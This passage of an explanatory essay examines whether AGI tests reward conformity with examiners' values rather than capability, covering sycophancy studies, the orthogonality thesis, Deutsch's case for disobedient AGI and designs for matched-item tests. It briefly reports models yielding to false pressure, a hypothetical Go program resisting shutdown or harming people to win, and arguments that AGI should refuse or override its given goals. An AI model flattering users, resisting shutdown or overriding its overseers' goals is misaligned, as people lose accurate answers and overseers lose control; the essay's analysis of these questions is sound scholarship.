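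The evidence on sycophancy is more mixed. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in to false pressure 18% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 was already so inclined to accept statements as true that it had little room to give in further. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave models wrong hints on 100 hard math problems. GPT-5.1 followed 8% of the hints, and the much weaker GPT-3.5 followed none, apparently because it couldn't construct an argument leading to the wrong answer. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed wrong hints 24% to 32% of the time.

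*SycoPhantasy* (2026) found the reverse among small models that grade descriptions of images, where the larger ones were far less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models of different ages and found no substantial trend towards greater sycophancy. The −66.8% figure therefore describes the chat models of 2024 on one test, which is not enough to infer that more intelligent systems must flatter more.

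A high leaderboard rank is weak evidence about a model's other propensities too. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions when they have the means, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' LMArena ratings and their safety.

### Why a high moral score cannot certify intelligence

ETHICS scores and capability may be correlated because they share a cause. In a primary school, children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older. Similarly, a model trained with more data and computing power becomes better at mathematics and also learns more about what people consider wrong. If a developer trains a model specifically on approved moral answers, its ETHICS score can rise without the usual improvement in its other abilities.

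Developers can raise this score directly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) found that models with only pre-training did much worse on ETHICS than the chatbots made from them, and that models fine-tuned on people's answers to moral questions generally did best. The pre-trained models may already have had much of the relevant knowledge, since the researchers improved their scores without any human answers, by searching for judgements that were consistent with each other. A low score can therefore underestimate what a model knows, and much of a high score may come from training on moral questions.

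Other experiments changed models' values without much effect on general ability. *Where Paths Split* (2026) used an adjustable control to lower the share of a model's choices that favoured one outlook on a set of moral dilemmas from 94.6% to 1.2%. Scores in mathematics, trivia and translation mostly held up, although two of the three models did noticeably worse near one end of the scale. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's score on HarmBench, where lower is safer, rose from 26.2 to 37.6 with one training method and fell from 26.2 to 14.7 with another. Its MMLU-Pro score stayed within 1 point of the original 63.0 in both cases. Graham and colleagues' experiment with opposed economic ideologies showed the same pattern.

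A correlation across many models can stay high even when it is badly wrong about one of them. Suppose 26 models come in exactly the same order on capability and on a moral test, so the correlation is 1. A developer then takes a model weaker than all of them and trains it on the moral test's answers until it comes first. Spearman's formula, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, gives

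ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 702) ÷ (27 × 728) ≈ 0.79

That is only slightly below the figure for ETHICS. A researcher could correctly report that the test tracks capability, but an examiner who relied on it would pick the weakest of the 27 models as the most intelligent.

R-Judge is a real test whose scoring rule rewards an even simpler strategy, always answering "unsafe". Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program using this strategy scores 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this beats five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. A model that has learned to condemn whatever its examiners condemn could score well for much the same reason.

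## Whether judgement about values is part of general intelligence

A tester could keep agreement out of a score by dropping every question that involves values, but the test might then leave out part of general intelligence, because working out what is worth aiming for also looks like a mental ability. Some philosophers separate intelligence from goals altogether. Others think that a generally intelligent system must be able to revise its goals, or even choose them. Another view is that there is no neutral way to decide whether judgement about values is part of general intelligence, because every definition of AGI reflects somebody's priorities.

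Three imagined systems help show where these positions differ. Each advises a fishing cooperative whose founders required every boat to go out every day of the season.

- The *planner* schedules crews, forecasts storms and finds buyers better than any person could. It never questions the founders' rule, and when herring become scarce it sends the boats further out.
- The *reciter* can explain the rule as a speech, a sermon or an exam answer. It gets stuck on cases the founders never discussed, such as two boats that have only one crew between them.
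- The *contrarian* has learned in training to object whenever someone invites criticism. It calls the rule short-sighted, and if someone asks it to criticise life jackets, it calls those short-sighted too.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for separating intelligence from goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a step towards something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, nearly every point on the graph is a possible agent. The argument runs roughly as follows:

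1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. A system can use that skill in pursuit of any goal.
3. Having more of the skill doesn't force a system to adopt or abandon any particular final goal.
4. So almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible.

One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

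Critics are most likely to attack the third step. They might say that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is good, and that this knowledge would change what it wanted. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, the criticism fails. Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An existing desire might override the new belief. A system might become extremely intelligent without ever forming beliefs that motivate action by themselves. Or its design might be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires.

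Whether judgement about values is part of general intelligence depends first on how we define "intelligence". Bostrom discusses a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because he uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at planning how to get what one wants, and the man could still be superb at that.

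The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people for defending this modest claim and then relying on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem likelier than the argument shows. In practice, goals and abilities may well be correlated. Ren and colleagues, for example, found that scores on a moral benchmark rose with general capability. Even so, examiners shouldn't treat good aims as proof of high capability if they can't rule out a highly capable system with terrible aims.

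The thesis also covers goals, not beliefs. If the planner sends the boats out because it believes herring always come back, its prediction is bad, which counts against its intelligence even on Bostrom's definition.

### Whether general intelligence includes reflecting on goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal, but doubt that it holds for general intelligence. They criticise the argument that AI threatens human survival because it may become superintelligent, escape human control and have any goal at all. They think "intelligence" means general intelligence in the claim that AI may become superintelligent, but instrumental intelligence in the claim that it may have any goal.

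They illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a young child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI readily suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but not that it might think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". If the program can think beyond the game to robbing a bank, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it couldn't also question its goal. People question their goals, and sometimes change them as a result.

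Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a system can consider a thought without coming to believe it. A more intelligent system can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to conclude that it is. The Go program can also consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", it will conclude that killing everyone isn't bad in itself.

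A system that reflects on its goal also needs a standard to judge that goal by. Häggström imagines a machine that exists to make paperclips and is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It still has its old goal while it is deciding, so it judges each option by how many paperclips would result, and nearly always keeps that goal. In odd cases, it would change its goal to get more paperclips. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine switches to preserving ecosystems, and promise 10^17 paperclips if it does.

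This reply assumes that a very intelligent system can have a stable final goal, and Häggström admits that his reasoning on this point is a little circular. The assumption would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and anyone who knew them had to act on them. Häggström calls the combination of these three contested claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it. He also describes an intermediate possibility, suggested by Stuart Armstrong, in which intelligent systems revise their goals until they settle on one of a limited number of end points.

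The two sides partly agree. Häggström rejects the idea that a superintelligent system might be unable to reflect on its goals, because it would then lack a mental ability that people have, but he denies that reflection would usually change those goals. Both sides would therefore find something missing in a planner that couldn't consider keeping the boats in harbour, but they would disagree about one that considered it carefully and sent them out anyway.

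### Epistemic and normative generality

Ben Geudens, who writes the newsletter Popular AI, wants tests of AGI to cover judgement about values. In *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence* (2026), published less than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, he proposes two requirements. *Epistemic generality* is the ability to re-examine and correct one's picture of the world, including assumptions supplied by someone else. *Normative generality* is the ability to re-examine the goals and values one has been given.

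Geudens starts from the fact that people haven't settled what is true or what is right. A system that acts still has to rank outcomes, so it needs some values as starting points. At present these come from developers, company policies and laws. If the system can revise its plans but never those starting points, it can't apply its intelligence to its most important premises. Geudens concludes that such an intelligence isn't general.

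Epistemic generality is mostly a capability, and testers can often check it against the facts. For example, they could give the planner an inflated estimate of the herring stock and see whether it infers the error from shrinking catches. Normative generality is harder to classify. Geudens wants a system to recognise when a goal is incoherent, based on false premises, destructive or unworthy of pursuit, and some of these judgements depend on values more than others.

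| Fault in the goal | Example | Does spotting it depend on values? |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | Every boat must go out daily, and every boat must spend Sundays in harbour | No |
| False premise | The rule assumes that the herring recover each winter, and they don't | No |
| Destructive | Daily fishing will wipe out the herring within five years | The forecast doesn't, but calling it a fault does |
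| Unworthy | Keeping boats busy isn't worth anyone's effort | Yes |

Recognising the first two faults and explaining why someone might think a goal destructive or unworthy are capabilities in the ordinary sense. Telling the founders that they were wrong and refusing to continue are propensities. Geudens tends to conflate capability and propensity. He asks why an artificial mind should be "forbidden" to revise its worldview, but a system can be able to do something that its training discourages.

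Geudens's proposal could also make the score depend on value conformity again. He has little confidence in governments as moral guardians of AI, and wants benchmarks to test whether a system can tell its creators that their goals are foolish. An examiner with similar politics might give full marks to a model that denounces a ministry's aims, and fail one that examined the same aims thoroughly and found them reasonable. Geudens could avoid this by giving credit for the examination instead of the verdict. A model would then earn marks for finding the contradiction about Sundays, whatever it concluded about the founders.

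A fair test would also require only that a system can examine any one of its premises while holding others fixed. Requiring it to question everything at once would be too much. A fisherman who gives up drinking for his daughter's sake is revising one goal in light of another, without questioning at that moment whether his daughter matters. If he doubted all his standards at once, he would have nothing left to decide with.

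Developers have reasons to limit how freely a model acts on its own judgement. *Governing AI through character* (2026), a study of Anthropic's public texts, describes how those texts treat some disagreement by the company's model Claude as legitimate, such as refusing a harmful request, and classify other disagreement as misalignment. Drawing such a line shapes a model's propensity to act on its judgement. The model may be equally able to see what is wrong with a goal whether or not the developer considers its disagreement legitimate.

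### Deutsch's disobedient machine

David Deutsch goes further than Geudens, because he thinks an AGI must choose its goals for itself. In Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the argument goes roughly like this:

1. To think is to create explanations, by guessing and then criticising the guesses, as the philosopher Karl Popper described.
2. Goals are ideas like any others, so a thinker creates and improves them along the way.
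3. Designers who fix a program's goal in advance close off the ideas that might have led to a better one.
4. So an AGI must be free to choose its own goals, and nobody can specify beforehand what its successful output would be.

A chess program can only try to win, whereas an AGI could also play for the most interesting position, invent a new game or refuse to play. Deutsch calls existing programs examples of TOM, the "Totally Obedient Moron", and says researchers should aim for a DATA, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application".

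This makes testing very awkward. Deutsch imagines a school that teaches disobedience, with an exam at the end of term and presumably extra credit for pupils who don't turn up. A pupil who disobeys because the exam requires it is obeying. Failure wouldn't prove much either, since an AGI could simply decline to show what it can do. Deutsch expects that people will know an AGI when they see one. He also suspects that testing a program while trying to turn it into an AGI would be counterproductive, or even immoral. (Six years later, he did accept Altman's suggestion that a theory of quantum gravity would change his mind.)

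The paradox arises only when the system knows that the examiner wants disobedience. If a tester asked for next week's fishing schedule and the system replied that the founders' rule would soon leave nothing to catch, it would be objecting without having been told to. But once developers learn what the testers are looking for, they can train a model to raise objections in schedules, which produces the contrarian. Even without such training, the test measures whether the system speaks up uninvited, which is a propensity.

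A deeper problem with the argument is that someone can refuse to give up a value and still be able to examine it. A doctor who will never help a patient to die may have spent years on the question and be able to state the opposing case better than its supporters can. Nobody would call her less intelligent for refusing. Deutsch could answer that she chose her position and might have chosen another, while a developer installed the machine's. But people didn't choose all their motives either. Marginal Revolution's *How to test for AGI?* asks what would be wrong with enslaving AIs only as much as nature has enslaved people to drives for sex and status. Deutsch might say that people can resist those drives, as a monk or a hunger striker does. That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the ability to resist a goal the test of intelligence, regardless of who supplied the goal.

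Deutsch's history of humanity also supports the distinction between capability and propensity. He argues that people invented hardly anything for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures suppressed new ideas in childhood. Yet he says these people had full human mental potential. If so, extreme conformity hid an ability they were born with. An examiner who concluded from their lack of invention that they had no intelligence would have mistaken propensity for capability.

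Deutsch also predicts that a stream of external rewards would be "poison" to creative thought. That looks too strong, since GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model trained with rewards, has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture. He can still say that people chose the problem, and that a model which finds proofs on request hasn't shown that it could decide to work on something else.

### Whether any definition of AGI can be neutral

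*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) treats the whole dispute as partly political. It starts from the idea that intelligence is a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. "Healthy" is another, because calling someone healthy describes their body and also judges it to be in a good state. Anyone who measures a thick concept has to decide which states or behaviours are good, and people with different values can reasonably disagree about that. Companies also want to build AGI, which raises the further question of what is worth building. So every definition of AGI includes social and political choices, even one presented as purely technical.

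Some value judgements in test design are easy to miss. *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, although they are no harder to measure than mental ones. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, by contrast, proposed a test that requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee. A designer who chooses between these approaches is deciding whether cooking and cleaning count as intelligent work. *Levels of AGI* also rejects a test in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million, partly because it might create safety risks. The concern is sensible, but it means that safety influenced a definition that was supposed to provide a common language.

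Bostrom's definition is also one of these choices. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that he could have counted the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence. They think the choice depends on whether people want machines that serve them completely or machines that can disagree with them about final goals. On this view, Bostrom and Deutsch disagree partly about what kind of machine to build.

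*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) develops the criticism further. One of the six traps it describes is presenting a goal as purely technical when it also involves social or ethical choices, and it includes Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example. Although their formula contains no list of approved goals, somebody still has to choose the reference machine, and counting only success at getting rewards already means accepting Bostrom's view over Deutsch's.

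A test can reflect its designers' judgement about what to measure without rewarding agreement with their values. In the decathlon, for example, a committee chose the ten events and the points for each, and a committee of marathon runners would have chosen differently. People can therefore dispute whether the winner is the best athlete, but the athletes' opinions don't affect how the length of a javelin throw is measured. A test of AGI can be fair in the same way, even if its choice of tasks is debatable, as long as none of the marks depend on whether the system shares the judges' opinions.

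One might also object that if every measure involves values, pointing this out can't help anyone tell a good test from a bad one. Doctors disagree about what health is and still measure blood pressure accurately. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give a good answer, which is to pursue specific goals and state them. A doctor can report a patient's blood pressure without deciding whether the patient is healthy, and a developer can report how well a model proves theorems without claiming that it is AGI. They mainly object to hiding value choices, which they don't regard as a flaw in themselves.

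Testers need to do more than state their choices. A ministry could openly declare that its test consists of questions about its own achievements, and the results would still be weak evidence of general intelligence. Testers also need to check whether the ranking holds under other reasonable choices, as GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 did on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery.

### Moral performance and moral competence

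If a test should include judgement about values, it has to measure that judgement without just rewarding the right opinions. In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap for doing this in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, they distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Performance means giving morally appropriate answers, while competence means giving them because of the considerations that matter morally. A child who recites the catechism could perform as well as a theologian who understands it, but only the theologian would be competent.

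*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated what speakers know about their language from how they use it on a given occasion. It also summarises three problems that the roadmap identifies.

The *facsimile problem* is that a model may copy moral reasoning from its training data, which probably includes most published dilemmas and the commentary on them. The researchers therefore recommend questions that no model has seen, such as one of theirs about artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

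*Moral multidimensionality* means that many considerations interact, and some that look important aren't. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Testers can vary relevant and irrelevant details and see which ones change the model's answer. They should also vary the format, since models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

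*Pluralism* is the hardest of the three. Moral norms differ between cultures, and a model can answer from several incompatible outlooks without having a stable one of its own. The researchers don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest that different cultures may need separate evaluations.

Most existing tests measure performance. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and found that they focused mainly on whether models matched human judgements about carefully prepared scenarios. Such scenarios can make a test too easy by pointing out what matters. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), compared models with people who weren't experts in ethics. The models generally did better than the people on standard scenarios, with GPT-4o ahead on four of five measures, according to MINT Lab's *Language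 Model Moral Competence*. When the researchers buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than the people. Newer models might not, but the experiment shows how much easier prepared scenarios can be.

### A test without a moral answer key

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) try to measure competence without deciding which answers are right, by testing only whether a model's decisions form a coherent pattern. In one of their three scenarios, an AI agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that it should act at once. Either choice is defensible, so the test penalizes neither, but the model's decisions must meet four conditions.

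| Condition | What it means for the chemical leak |
|---|---|
| Verdict stability | Rewording the case doesn't change the decision |
| Monotonicity | As the leak gets worse, the model may change its decision once but not switch back and forth |
| Decisiveness | The model makes nearly the same choice each time it meets the same case |
| Pareto viability | If everyone affected wants the leak stopped and the manager allows it, the model stops it |

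The researchers wrote each case in five wordings at five levels of severity and ran each of these 25 versions 100 times per model. To measure stability, they take the variance of the decision rates across the five wordings, s², and subtract the part that luck would explain:

variance due to wording = s² − p(1 − p) ÷ n

Here *p* is the average rate at which the model acts and *n* is the number of runs per wording. If a model stops the leak in 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90% of runs, then s² is 0.16, and chance accounts for 0.0025 of it. The remaining 0.1575 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points due to wording alone.

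None of the nine leading models was coherent in all three scenarios. Rewording alone changed how often a model made a given decision by up to 99 percentage points, and a model that did well in one scenario didn't reliably do well in another. Libert and colleagues suggest that such agents aren't yet the kind of thing that can be aligned with anyone's values. That is a bold conclusion to draw from three scenarios, especially since the method uses no human baseline and people are often inconsistent too. The results are still a good reason not to infer a model's values from its answer to one version of a question.

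### The Moral Turing Test

In a moral Turing test, judges try to tell a machine's moral judgements from a person's. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 scenarios, some moral and some not, from 30 people and two versions of GPT-3.5. Another 153 people then judged whether a person or a machine had written each answer and said whether they agreed with it. They received a small bonus for each correct identification.

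The judges guessed authorship correctly 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one, so both models failed. But on the most personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, the judges agreed with the newer model's answers more than with the human ones. They also tended to disagree with answers they believed came from a machine, regardless of who had written them. Their guesses about authorship relied partly on length, typing errors and words like "I".

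The models tested are now obsolete, so the detection rates are weak evidence about current ones. The method would still be flawed with newer models, because a machine can fail the test by spelling correctly, and a human judge's approval depends partly on who the judge thinks is speaking. Garcia and colleagues measured resemblance and approval, which are at best measures of moral performance. A machine with sound reasons and unfamiliar conclusions might fail a Moral Turing Test even though it would pass a good test of competence.

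### The planner, the reciter and the contrarian

The four positions give the fishing cooperative's systems different verdicts.

| Position | Planner | Reciter | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation (Bostrom) | Highly intelligent, if the rule is its goal and not a false belief | Little sign of intelligence | Little sign of intelligence |
| Revisability (Geudens) | Not general if it can't examine the rule | Not general | Not general, though it could pass a careless test |
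| Disobedience (Deutsch) | Not an AGI | Not an AGI | Not an AGI, because it dissents on instruction |
| No neutral test (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) | Depends on whether the definition includes judging goals | Fails any definition that requires handling new cases | Depends on what the definition counts as good criticism |

The reciter does badly on nearly every view, although it might score very well on moral performance. One unfamiliar case about two boats and one crew is enough to show its weakness.

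Counting objections is an unreliable way to test for independence, because the contrarian objects whether or not anything is wrong. Suppose a tester shows it 20 rules, ten of which contain a contradiction. It objects to all 20, so it catches every contradiction, but its objections don't help the tester tell the faulty rules from the sound ones. A more thoughtful system objects to eight of the faulty rules and one of the sound ones. A tester who counted only the contradictions caught would rank the thoughtful system below the contrarian.

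The four positions differ on the planner, partly because two different kinds of mind could produce its behaviour. One can't consider whether boats should ever stay in harbour, while the other can but remains loyal to the founders. Both would do well on most of Libert and colleagues' conditions, since sending the boats out every day is stable, monotonic and decisive. They would fail only if the crews, the owners and everyone in authority wanted a day in harbour and the planner still sent the boats out.

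A tester could learn more by asking the planner to advise a rival cooperative whose only rule is to keep the herring alive. If it produces a sensible scheme of quotas and rest days, and can explain what evidence would count against its own founders' rule, then it can reason about goals it doesn't pursue, as Müller and Cannon, Häggström and Geudens all expect of a general intelligence. Its tendency to follow the founders' rule is then a propensity. If it can plan everything except rest days, it is closer to what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a strange intelligence, with superhuman skill and a gap that hardly any fisherman would have.

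## Designing a test that separates capability from conformity

Asking the planner to advise a rival cooperative is informative because it changes the goal without changing the difficulty of the reasoning. A test of general intelligence could do the same throughout, changing which side the right answer favours and checking whether the score changes. A full procedure has seven steps. Researchers have tried parts of most of them separately, but running all seven on one model is still a proposal.

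| Step | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Checkable outcomes | Skill at tasks where events or a computer settle the result | Tried |
| 2. Matched items | Reasoning towards unwelcome answers | Tried with people; the 400-pair version for models is a proposal |
| 3. Stating opposing views | Understanding of positions the model doesn't favour | Partly tried |
| 4. Loaded wording | Whether slanted phrasing changes an answer | Tried for opinions; mostly a proposal for reasoning |
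| 5. Opposite steering | Whether the score depends on the model's ideology | Tried for school mathematics; otherwise a proposal |
| 6. Opposed graders and a reciting program | Whether the marking rewards agreement | Proposal |
| 7. Separate reporting | Capability and expressed values, side by side | Partly tried |

### Outcomes that need nobody's approval

The test should start with tasks whose results don't depend on the examiner's opinions, such as writing a program that must pass hidden checks or making a forecast that can be compared with what happens. The examiner should write the tasks after the model has finished training, so that it can't rely on memorised answers. Ng also favours undisclosed tasks because a fixed set of questions covers only a small part of intelligence.

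Forecasts are especially useful for political subjects, because events can settle some of what people argue about. Testers can score them with the Brier score, where a lower penalty is better:

penalty = (probability given − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a government abolishes its steel tariff, and the party's model gives a 90% chance that manufacturers will employ more people a year later. If they don't, its penalty is 0.81. A model that gave 40% gets 0.16, and one that gives 50% for every question always gets 0.25. Agreeing with the party therefore lowers a model's penalty only when the party is right. A single result could easily be luck, so testers would need hundreds of questions, and they should let both parties propose them.

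Proofs give even cleaner results. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve a puzzle called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Solving 3-SAT means setting switches on or off to satisfy many conditions, each involving up to three switches, and the size is the number of switches. Fortnow reports that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many results about other problems had assumed the hypothesis, so a system that only repeated its field's working assumptions would have wrongly accepted it.

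The proof is very strong evidence of depth in theoretical computer science, but not of generality. The problem had an exact statement, and a computer could check a proposed answer. A council deciding whether to close a village school has neither advantage. The proof also doesn't show whether the system could quickly learn a new filing system. Nor does it give a success rate within its own field, because one announced success doesn't show how many attempts failed. To estimate that rate, testers would have to choose a list of open problems in advance and report every result.

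Even these tasks can give misleading results. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement matches the announced result. A model can also write a program that passes the hidden checks but fails on other inputs.

### Kahan's experiment with gun control and skin cream

A test that uses only questions with checkable outcomes leaves out much of the reasoning that people do about politics. Some of it can be tested with matched items, which are pairs of questions with the same logic and difficulty that differ only in which side's views the correct answer favours.

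Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a question of this kind. Each person saw a table of invented results about either a skin cream or a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The two versions for each topic had identical numbers, but the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct conclusion. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives a similar example about gun control:

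| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 25% |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 | 16% |

These data favour gun control, because crime fell in a larger share of the cities with gun control than of those without it. A common mistake is to notice that crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and only 107 without it, and conclude that gun control increases crime. That comparison ignores that the table contains more than twice as many cities with gun control as without it. If the headings "rose" and "fell" are swapped, the same arithmetic counts against gun control.

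In Kahan's study, 59% of participants got their question wrong. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question, whichever conclusion was correct. On the gun ban question, numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when it contradicted their side. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues think numerate people did the harder calculation when the obvious reading of the data was unwelcome, and otherwise settled for that reading.

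Later studies support the gap more than the claim that numeracy widens it. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested 2,355 Americans on five topics. Participants were 9.3 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them equally whether it did or not. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration and also found the gap, without extra polarisation among the numerate. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that a more capable model will have a larger or smaller gap.

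Stagnaro and colleagues also separated the effect of political identity from that of prior belief. People did about 6 points better when the answer matched what they already believed about the policy, and about 8 points better when it suited their political identity. The distinction matters for language models because their training data includes real research on gun control, so a model might have good reason to distrust a table that contradicts that research. Matched items should therefore use invented places and policies, and the questions should be only about what the table shows.

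### Motivated reasoning studies repeated with language models

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four older political experiments with ten language models. The original researchers had encouraged some people to think as partisans, for example by telling them that they would have to justify their party affiliation, and others to be accurate. They then asked everyone about policies such as oil drilling. The models' average answers mostly did not rise and fall across the conditions in a pattern similar to people's. The highest correlation for any model in any study was 0.53, and most were below 0.3.

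This result doesn't show that the models reason impartially. The researchers asked them for opinions on policies and ratings of arguments, so the experiments can't show whether a model misreads a table that contradicts its outlook. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to include in all four comparisons. The original studies appeared between 2013 and 2016, so the models' training data may have included information about those policies.

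The models in the main experiments also had no assigned political identity. Pate and colleagues cite earlier work in which models told to play a particular kind of person showed something like motivated reasoning. In one of the four studies, they gave some models demographic descriptions, but those models still didn't reproduce the human pattern. The evidence is too mixed to predict how a politically steered model would do on matched items, so testers have to measure it.

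### A worked example with 400 pairs

Suppose testers write 400 matched pairs of items and give them to two models that lean the same way politically. They present the two items in each pair in separate sessions, so that neither model can use one to answer the other.

| | Correct answer suits the model's ideology | Correct answer goes against it | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 points |
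| Model B | 82% | 80% | 81% | 2 points |

The averages are nearly the same, so a leaderboard would show the two models as equally capable. If three-quarters of the items had suited their shared ideology, A would have looked better, scoring 85% to B's 81.5%. The gaps show that A's accuracy depends far more on whether the correct conclusion suits that ideology.

Some of each gap could be luck. If the two sides are independent, with *n* items on each, the standard error of a gap is

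√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares correct on the two sides. With 400 items per side, this gives about 2.7 points for A and 2.8 for B. A's gap is more than seven times its standard error, so luck is a very poor explanation. B's is less than one standard error, and its true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −3 to 7 points.

Independence is a cautious assumption, because both items in a pair use the same arithmetic and a model that fails one will often fail the other. If B got only the welcome version right in 20 pairs and only the unwelcome version in 12, its gap would still be 2 points, but the standard error would fall to about 1.4 points.

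Testers should also include a neutral version of each item, as Kahan did with the skin cream. If A scores 80% on those, its ideology seems to add 10 points on the welcome side and remove 10 on the unwelcome side. If it scores 90%, its ideology seems to remove 20 points on the unwelcome side and add none on the other.

A large gap could mean that A can't reason its way to unwelcome conclusions or that it just won't state them. To help tell which, the tester can ask first for the two percentages and then for the conclusion. If A correctly calculates 25% and 16% but still says that gun control made things worse, its arithmetic is sound and the more likely problem is its propensity to favour one conclusion. A police department that relied on A's advice would be misled either way, but a developer would need to know which fault to fix.

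### Stating the other side's case

Matched items test whether a model can follow evidence to an unwelcome conclusion, but not whether it understands the people who favor that conclusion. Writing on Econlib in 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test to check for such understanding. To pass, someone has to state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as the people who hold it.

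Noahpinion's *against ideological turing test* (2014) argues against the ideological Turing test but quotes Caplan's protocol for it. Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. The economist Paul Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

A language model could take the impostor's place. If readers couldn't tell it from the five people, it would get about a sixth of the votes, or 20 out of 120. Even 28 votes would be within about two standard errors of chance, assuming readers voted independently. The test should include both liberal and libertarian readers, because success with only one group might just reflect the model's own views.

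Caplan also suggested that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it properly and still reject it. That inference seems weak for language models, since developers can steer the same model towards either side. Passing the test would be evidence that the model understands a view, whatever the view's merits.

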